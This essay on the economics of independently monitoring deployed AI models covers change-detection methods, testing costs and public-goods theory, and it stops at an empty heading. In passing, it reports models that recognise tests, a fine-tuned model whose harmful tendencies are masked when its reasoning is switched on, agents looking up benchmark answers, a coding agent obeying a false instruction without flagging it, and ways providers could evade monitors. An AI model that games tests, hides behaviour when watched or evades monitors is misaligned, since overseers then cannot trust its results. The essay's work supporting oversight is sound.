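# The Economics of Independent Third-Party Monitoring of AI Model Behaviour

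## What independent monitoring of AI models is and who does it

Independent monitoring of AI models is the repeated testing of models in public use by organisations that neither build nor own them. These organisations, called third-party evaluators, send a model questions and tasks, record its answers, and compare them with earlier ones. They measure how often the model deceives, refuses a request or exceeds its instructions. They are most concerned with models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because models change after release, the testing and its funding have to continue.

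### How a model reaches its users, and where it can change

A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and software that turns those numbers into text. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A customer's program sends some text and the name of a model. The provider routes the request to a machine and may add standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the customer's text. A classifier, a smaller program trained to spot dangerous requests, may block the text. Otherwise, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and another filter may check the answer before the customer receives it. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.

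Customers see what they send to a model and what it returns, but very little of what happens in between. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make there into three layers. At the model layer, the provider changes the weights through further training or through quantization, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, tools, the rules that route requests, and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session.

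*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explains why we should expect a released model's behaviour to change while its capabilities stay fairly steady. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Developers regularly update the model's weights through fine-tuning, a later and much cheaper stage that shapes how the model responds.

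The same weights can also behave differently at different endpoints, so an evaluator who tests one endpoint has not tested the others. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq, which serves the same model, does not.

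### The evidence for undisclosed change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem of changing model behaviour widely known. It compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. These models are now long obsolete. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes among 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that a model ought not to answer directly in March, and 5% in June. The share of its answers to 50 easy programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

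Some of this variation could have been chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Chen and colleagues checked for this using an opinion survey. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of answers in one case and 7.0% in the other, whereas 27% of the opinions changed between the March and June versions.

Many readers partly misread the alarming results. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which made the code fail when run unedited. Once the researchers stripped the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The results on prime numbers were more disputed. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only primes. When the newsletter's writers tried 500 composites, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the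 June version nearly always answered "composite", so the default guess had changed. Chen and colleagues' revised test, with composites added, still shows a large fall. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites in the range, including easily recognised even numbers, whereas the newsletter's writers left out every number with a factor below 30. In any case, the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, a policy that scores about 50% on a test split evenly between primes and composites.

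So the study shows a change in behaviour but no clear loss of ability. The newsletter concedes that the two can feel much the same to someone whose software depends on the model. The more important limitation here is that Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered under separate names. They did not catch the company altering a version that it had promised to hold fixed. In July of that year, OpenAI acknowledged that performance might get worse on some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all and thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger issue.

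Three years later, Abraham, of Pivotal Research, and Bucknall, of the University of Oxford, investigated that complaint systematically by asking whether an outsider could find out from public information which model a provider is serving and whether anyone has tested it for safety. They studied nine developers that sell API access (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. One rater scored each developer on 29 questions, citing a source and a passage for every score, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The researchers used archived copies of pages that had changed.

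The nine developers scored an average of 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven publish quantitative safety results, and all nine put a date or version in their model names, but none gives outsiders a way to match the model that answers a request to the safety evaluation that describes it. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and no public information links the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest. It reports that it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version, but customers still have to trust the company that the API serves that version.

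A model's name can also mislead because many providers offer aliases, names that they can point at a newer model whenever they like. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of which dated version each alias currently points to.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, not the number of changes, and they say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. They define a silent update as one without public disclosure, so their most vivid example of a changing model does not strictly count, because DeepSeek recorded its ten releases in public notes. The use of a single rater also leaves some doubt about individual scores. Even with these limits, the findings are a problem for anyone who relies on a published evaluation, because behaviour can differ sharply between versions, one name can cover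 many versions, and an unannounced change would leave no trace in the documents. To find such a change, an outsider has to test the endpoint itself, either through change detection, which shows only that something is different, or by measuring behaviour, which is more thorough but more expensive.

Benchmarking a model may breach the developer's terms of service, which restrict it at six of the nine developers. Cohere forbids benchmarking outright, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products that could plausibly apply to an evaluator. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns. Because OpenAI is a competitor, the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would enforce the clause against a nonprofit evaluator.

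### Four activities that go by similar names

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, observes that most outside testing of frontier models so far has happened before release and through external interfaces. In testing before release, a developer gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during or at the end of training. OpenAI says it began doing this with GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the company said it had given evaluators early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a more recent case, the evaluator's July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) for strategic deception, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own) and sabotage.

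Testing a model before release lets the developer fix what the evaluators find. But the evaluators cannot see how the public will use the model or how it will change later. If they receive only the final checkpoint, they also cannot see what happened inside the company beforehand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave outside the test.

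Continuous outside monitoring begins after that work ends. The evaluator buys access as any customer would and repeats its tests for as long as the model is in use. If the contract terms allow this, it needs no invitation. It tests the endpoint as customers use it, including the filters and system prompt. It can detect changes at any layer but usually can't identify their cause, because it sees neither the weights nor the routing. It also can't test unreleased models or see other customers' conversations, and its test questions can be recognizable as tests, just as they can before release. A good result for an API endpoint may not apply to the same company's chatbot, because none of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that offer both discloses which dated version the chatbot runs. The methods are also unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops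 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, which identified many gaps and drew repeated requests for guidance.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. Two such agreements with OpenAI date from November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would spend four months at the company, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Embedded evaluators can study causes and procedures that cannot be studied through an API, but they see only what the agreement allows, at one company and for a fixed time. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry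 it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's programme falls well short of its promise. The terms and funding of these arrangements raise separate questions about independence.

Some work falls between the categories. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers supplied their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning text, and private information about how they use and monitor AI. The exercise resembles monitoring in that METR intends to repeat it periodically, regardless of public release dates. But it assesses companies and depends on their cooperation, and it does not track an endpoint from week to week.

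Finally, developers monitor their own traffic. They can examine real users' requests on a scale no outside evaluator could match, and they can act immediately. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) mentions that OpenAI watches users' requests and bans accounts that raise too many flags. Much of this monitoring is surveillance of users and covers the model only incidentally. The public learns only what the company decides to publish. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the general problem as companies writing their own tests and then grading themselves.

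### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit in the field, tests how much frontier models can do on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the latter in partnership with the model's developer. Developers have also given METR free access and tokens, so even a nonprofit's costs can depend on the companies it assesses.

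University groups tend to run individual studies rather than monitor models continuously. Chen and his co-authors, at Stanford and Berkeley, compared models' behaviour on two dates and published their prompts and the models' responses for others to use. Companies also test models. In its survey answers, OpenAI named the security firm Pattern Labs as one of its outside testers. Government testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release with the developers' consent, but the developers have no obligation to heed them, as Transformer complained.

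Volunteers are the hardest kind of monitor to define. Individual developers write in public about the models they build on, as Willison did in 2023 when he complained of undocumented changes. A dated blog post costs very little and can draw attention to a problem, but measuring a model's behaviour requires asking it the same questions in the same way, month after month. Few people can do this more demanding work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

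### The economic terms, and three questions

An evaluator's fixed costs, such as the salaries of the people who design the tests, stay the same however much testing it does. Its marginal cost is the cost of running the tests one more time on one endpoint. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of tests costs $200,000 to develop and $50 to run. The average cost per run is $50 plus $200,000 divided by the number of runs, which is $2,050 at 100 runs and $70 at 10,000. An evaluator that does many runs can therefore charge prices at which one that does few would lose money.

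Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. An evaluator's working hours are rival, since a researcher who spends the morning on an OpenAI model cannot spend it on a Google one. The transcripts that Chen and colleagues released are non-rival, because any number of people can read them without using them up. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Test results are excludable when they are behind a subscription, but not once they are on an open website. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, while a club good is excludable but non-rival.

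The economics of monitoring reduces to three questions. Will those who want the results of continuous monitoring cover its fixed and marginal costs year after year? Are shared records of model behaviour a public good, which markets would be expected to undersupply? And what happens to small evaluators when a frontier developer, with far more money than any of them, buys monitoring, builds it, gives it away or funds it?

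## What it costs to watch a model continuously

Checking whether an endpoint has changed can cost less than a dollar a year, while measuring how the model now behaves can cost thousands of dollars each time. An evaluator's budget therefore depends largely on how often it has to measure behaviour.

### Detecting a change

The obvious way to detect a change in a model is to run the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, repeatedly and compare the scores. In 2025, a project called DailyBench did this four times a day for five models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their alternative, log-probability tracking, costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

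A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the five to twenty highest probabilities. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these numbers a little, even if the visible text stays the same. They also fluctuate when the weights haven't changed, because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different machines. The evaluator has to distinguish real shifts from this noise.

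To do so, it sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities, repeating this many times in each of two periods. For each token that turns up, it averages the log-probability within each period. It then takes the gap between the two averages and averages that gap over all the tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods. Finally, the evaluator shuffles all the samples into two random groups, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If shuffling almost never produces an S as large as the original, the endpoint has probably changed.

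The price is low because each request is tiny. Hourly sampling takes 8,760 requests a year, each averaging 1.4 input tokens and one output token. At the researchers' GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the annual cost is 8,760 × (1.4 × $3 + $12) ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.14. On the same schedule, a method that compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts costs $146 a year, and one that scores 100 algebra questions costs $332.

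Chauvin and colleagues compared the three methods on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the text comparison 0.670. The margins of error of the top two overlap, so log-probability tracking's only clear advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price.

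The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Because they had no record of when real changes happened, they flagged a change only when S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

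When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore only probable, and nobody outside the companies knows what caused them.

A provider can also make this kind of monitoring harder or impossible. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could even recognise the monitoring requests and give them consistent answers, though this could damage its reputation if anyone found out.

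Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for log-probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same score. API users can usually set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of token. At temperature zero, the model should always return the top-scoring token. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding and fluctuations in the computation make it return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts returning the same token every time.

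At low temperature, a small update can greatly change which token the model picks if the top two are nearly tied. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the chance of getting the higher-scoring one at temperature T is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T)). At T = 0.001, each token has a 50% chance when the scores are tied, and an update that moves d by only 0.01 raises the chance of the higher-scoring one to 99.995%. If d had started at 1, the same update would have made no visible difference.

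To set up the method, the evaluator sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It picks five of them and samples each 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. At each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and compares the new mix with the old one. A single prompt would often cause false alarms, because when a prompt's answers are split evenly between two options, three samples will all match a quarter of the time.

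Setting up an endpoint for monitoring costs less than half a cent, and checking it hourly would cost an average of $0.52 a year. That average comes from fairly cheap endpoints, which charged a mean of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost an estimated $2.20 a year. The live test checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

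The researchers found border inputs at 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed outright on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the evaluator cannot see the first token the model produces. This may be a bigger problem with frontier models, whose developers often keep raw reasoning private.

Other detectors request more text and cost more. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set, but it gives no price. If each request used 20 tokens of input and five of output, six rounds a day at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $210 a year. Because the prompts are the same for every endpoint, the system can also compare providers that serve the same model, and an evaluator could use it to decide which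 endpoints need separate testing.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of resellers that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. The auditor asks obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers the same way each time, sometimes wrongly, and counts how often the reseller's answers differ. An audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, or about $35 a year if repeated weekly. The test is designed to ignore small differences in how a provider runs the model. It also uses the developer's own endpoint as the reference, so it would not be suitable for checking the developer.

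None of these methods can show whether a model has become worse. When Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The change was real, but detecting it gave no evidence that the model had become more dangerous.

A detector that reports no change is also weak evidence of safety. If a developer loosens a filter that blocks only requests about weapons, the answer to the prompt "x" will stay the same and the detector will miss the change. Faults that affect only part of the traffic are hard to catch too. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

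### Measuring behaviour

To find out what a change means, an evaluator has to test the behaviour it cares about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, which requests for one token at a time could not have revealed.

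Some behavioural tests are very cheap. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) sends identical prompts to dozens of models. In one test, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous when the model disagrees. Studies like this cost a median of three cents per model. Another test, which costs about $2 per agent, is for coding agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps). It gives them an instruction based on a claim that the project's own documentation contradicts. OpenAI's Codex went along with the instruction without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

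These prices challenge the idea that only rich organisations can measure behaviour. But six replies can reveal only a very large difference, and the behaviour that worries evaluators most may be rare. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers rises from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs roughly this many independent replies from each version:

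n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies, the figure Kaplan gives. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many. Rewording the same questions is a poor way to reach the total, because answers to similar questions tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this agreement multiplied the variance by up to three.

At a cent per reply, 4,000 chat replies cost $40. Agent runs cost more because a single task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. At that price, using 4,000 runs to detect a change in one behaviour of one model would cost $7,360.

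The $40,000 also works out at about $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents (2026)* gives a much lower median of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the same leaderboard's benchmarks. The two figures are compatible because the $4,400 is a mean, which expensive runs pull up, and it often includes several versions of an agent built on the same model. All such figures need some caution, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks (2026)* found that published leaderboard costs can differ from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7.

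Costs also vary widely with the task and the model. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction finance, costs at most $2.98 on open-weight models and about $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, collects prices for more demanding tests.

| Test | One evaluation | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
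| Conversational assays | One study of one model | About $0.03 (median) | Parikh |
| Coding-agent assay | One agent, six scenarios three times each | About $2 | Parikh |
| CFAgentBench | 40 finance tasks, five times each | $0.78–$57 | *CFAgentBench* |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 | Hugging Face |
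| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Most of the expensive tests measure ability rather than deception or sabotage. Kapoor and colleagues note that agent evaluations rarely report their costs, so good figures for safety tests are hard to find. But a safety test that gives an agent a long task will use tokens in much the same way, so these prices are probably a fair guide.

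These cost figures also mostly cover a single attempt at each task, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hugging Face reports that performance on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to be consistent across eight runs. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026, the leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

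Grading the results also costs money. PaperBench has 8,316 separate grading criteria. Grading all 20 papers with OpenAI's small o3-mini model costs $1,320, while the larger o1 would cost about $16,600, twice as much as having the agent attempt the replications. A better grader is not always worth the money. In Kaplan's tests, the grader accounted for only 2–16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better grader.

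Automated grading still needs human checks. Parikh has a person read a sample of transcripts to write the scoring categories, and then compares the AI graders' labels with those of a person who has not seen them. People cannot read everything. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 60 years of full-time reading. But skipping the logs is risky. With AI help, Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one agent's software had leaked test data, after they had paid for a significant number of runs. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 200 transcripts and costs $60 an hour, human review adds $2,000 to the cost of a battery (the set of tests an evaluator runs together).

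Tests also need upkeep. Setting up one benchmark could take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the job. Several of their agents stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from its API. Tests also have to be replaced when models become too good at them or the questions end up in training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* argues that the cost of replacing them rises faster and faster as models improve, because few people can write questions hard enough for the best ones. That argument is about capability tests, but a test of whether a model lies also needs new scenarios once the old ones are public, even if it needn't become harder in the same way.

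### A worked budget

These costs fit into a simple formula:

annual cost = staff and infrastructure + models × (detection cost + battery cost × runs per year)

The cost of running the test battery should include API fees, repeated runs, grading and human review of each run. Designing and maintaining the tests is a fixed cost, so it should be counted under staff costs.

An evaluator that runs a $5,000 battery of tests on each of 20 models every month would spend 20 × $5,000 × 12, or $1.2 million a year. The $5,000 is close to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average per model. Hourly change detection with border inputs, at $2.20 per model, would add $44 in total. If the evaluator ran the battery only when the detector signalled a change, and each model changed six times a year, the annual testing bill would fall to $600,000.

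Five staff would add $1 million a year, at an invented but plausible $200,000 each including overheads. The total is then $2.2 million with monthly testing and $1.6 million with testing after alarms, so halving the number of tests cuts the whole budget by only 27%. The table shows how the balance between staff and testing costs changes with the price of the battery. The $40,000 row could represent the same $5,000 battery run eight times.

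| Cost of one battery | Total, monthly testing | Staff share | Total, six tests a year | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1.12 million | 89% | $1.06 million | 94% |
| $5,000 | $2.2 million | 45% | $1.6 million | 63% |
| $40,000 | $10.6 million | 9% | $5.8 million | 17% |

With monthly testing, running the battery costs more than staff once the price per run exceeds about $4,200. Below that price, salaries are the main expense, and cheaper testing reduces the evaluator's total costs only slightly. Far above it, the total depends almost entirely on how often the battery runs. The cost of detection is negligible in every row. Reusing other evaluators' results, as Hugging Face recommends, could further reduce the number of runs.

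A detector may trigger more or fewer than six tests a year, because the evidence on how often endpoints change is mixed. Log-probability tracking found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while the eight changes that border inputs revealed imply about 2.4. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. At the other extreme, Leshin and colleagues found that the provider DeepInfra's version of the Kimi K2 model set off an alarm at nearly every check in November 2025. It would make no sense to run a $5,000 battery after each of those alarms, so the evaluator would have to report the endpoint as unstable and test it on a fixed schedule.

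False alarms affect the total cost more than the detector's price does. Hourly checks of 20 endpoints amount to 175,200 checks a year. If one in 1,000 gave a false alarm, the evaluator would run about 175 needless batteries at a cost of $876,000, more than the $600,000 it hoped to save. A sensible evaluator would set a high threshold, as Chauvin and colleagues did, or confirm an alarm with a cheap second test before running the full battery. Either choice makes the evaluator more likely to miss a small change.

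I would not be safe to rely on alarms alone, either.

An evaluator that tested only after the detector raised an alarm would miss a loosened filter that the detector's harmless prompts never trigger. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when someone discovers a new way around its safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to run four of the six tests quarterly, whether or not there has been an alarm, and reserve the other two for responding to alarms. The evaluator also needs a full set of results from before the change to compare with the new ones.

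### Will cheaper tokens solve the problem?

Falling token prices have not made the best AI models cheaper to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on those benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year. Better models are often larger, and they generate much more text while reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the best model uses 100 times as many, running it costs ten times more.

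The estimate for the best models is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The average cost of benchmarking all models in the data stayed flat or rose. An evaluator's costs still depend heavily on which way prices move. If the price of the $5,000 battery tripled every year, monthly testing of 20 models would cost $10.8 million a year after two years. If the price fell by a factor of five every year, the same testing would cost $48,000 a year, but the $1 million staff bill would remain.

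Monitoring also benefits less from falling prices than ordinary use does. Customers can switch to a newer, cheaper model that performs as well, but an evaluator has to keep using the model it is monitoring, and Gundlach and colleagues found that companies rarely change the price of an existing proprietary model. The evaluator can switch to a cheaper grader, as long as it uses that grader for both the old and new answers.

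Longer tasks raise costs further. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step, which is why about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* are input. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step task uses 210,000 input tokens and a 40-step task uses 820,000, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the input. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the increase in cost.

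Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less (2026)* reports that running 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, costs $41–$80, compared with about $225 for all of them. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing how models rank, but agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Preserving a ranking is also easier than detecting a small change in one model. With a fifth of the questions, the smallest change an evaluator can reliably detect is more than twice as large.

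AI may also reduce staff costs. Kaplan, the sole author of the study of drift, used Anthropic's Claude to help produce the code, analyses and drafts of the paper. But Kaplan also found a problem that adds to the cost of testing. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to questions about its own power and resources looked almost the same as those of a version trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. To catch this, an evaluator has to test both settings, which can double the number of runs, and some APIs may not allow it.

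Lower token prices help even less with models that recognise tests. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to know that it was being evaluated. It is uncertain how much this distorts results in general. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones revealed no less drift than the others. Another study that Kaplan cites found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Neither result rules out that a model could hide its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan suggests using questions drawn unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal state. Developers hold most of the real conversations and all of the internal states of closed models, so an outside evaluator would need their cooperation as well as money.

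## Whether shared records of model behaviour are a public good

If ten evaluators each monitored the same 20 models, each would spend at least $1.6 million a year, based on the worked budget, and they would mostly collect the same results. One of them could do the work and share its record with the rest, but someone would still have to pay for it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation infrastructure a public good because everyone needs it and nobody has enough reason to build it alone. That is true of some records of model behaviour, but a company could sell others.

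### Samuelson's condition and the free rider

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson defined a public good as one that a person can consume without leaving less for others. KEI's *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions, quotes his 1955 equations. When two people divide a total X of a private good, their shares add up to the total: X = X₁ + X₂. With a public good, each consumes all of it: X₁ = X₂ = X.

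This definition covers only non-rivalry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Richard Musgrave introduced the test of exclusion in 1959. A password-protected database is therefore a public good by Samuelson's definition but a club good by the current one.

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good is worth supplying. The buyer of an ordinary good stops when one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. All the users of a public good benefit from the same unit, so their benefits have to be added together before anyone compares them with the cost:

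MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the marginal benefit to user i, or what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is the marginal cost. Suppose ten companies use a record, and each round of tests costs $5,000. The first round in a year is worth $2,000 to each company, and each later round is worth $150 less than the one before. Together, the companies value the first round at $20,000 and the eleventh at $5,000, so the evaluator should run eleven rounds. But a company that considered only its own benefit would buy none, because even the first round is worth less than $5,000 to it.

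The arithmetic is simpler for a record that is either made or not. Suppose a record costs $400,000 to make and ten users each value it at $60,000. It is worth making because its total value is $600,000, but no single user will pay $400,000 for it. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $40,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead. A user who can read the record without paying does better, gaining the full $60,000. This is called free riding, and if all ten users try it, no one will make the record.

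The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents free riding as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Two people each value a good at 100, and it costs 150. Someone who pays alone loses 50 while the other gains 100, so neither pays, although splitting the cost equally would leave each 25 better off.

Failure looks more certain in this game than it is, because a lone contributor has to pay the whole bill. An organiser could instead collect pledges and cancel them if the total fell short. Seven of the ten users could then cover the $400,000 at about $57,000 each and still gain a little. None of the seven would want to withdraw, because the other six would have to pay about $67,000 each, more than the record is worth to them, and the deal would collapse. The hard part would be agreeing on which three users pay nothing.

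People also free ride less in experiments than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, each player receives some money and can put any amount of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. Contributions usually reach 40–60% of the total that would be best for the group. They rise when players can talk to each other but fall as the game is repeated, so monitoring that needs new money every year may struggle to keep its funding. The players are often students with small sums at stake, so these results are only a rough guide to how companies would behave.

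### A user large enough to pay alone

If an eleventh user valued the record at $500,000, that user could pay the entire $400,000 cost and still gain $100,000, while the other ten would receive $600,000 of benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a group will probably get its public good without any agreement if one member's benefit exceeds the whole cost.

Olson also showed that such a user will normally buy too little. In the earlier example, each round of the record costs $5,000. If the first round is worth $8,000 to the large user and each later round is worth $500 less than the one before, the large user will stop after seven rounds, because an eighth would be worth less to it than the $5,000 cost. For all eleven users together, twelve rounds are worth running. The small companies won't pay for the other five, because the eighth round is worth only $950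 to each of them.

The large user also decides what to test. A bank might pay to find out whether models misread loan applications, but have no interest in whether they would sabotage safety research. Governments, the biggest corporate customers and frontier developers are all plausible large users, although developers' money could compromise an evaluator's independence. Olson's argument is a good reason to expect some records to exist, but they may not cover the behaviour that matters most to the public.

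### Which records are public goods?

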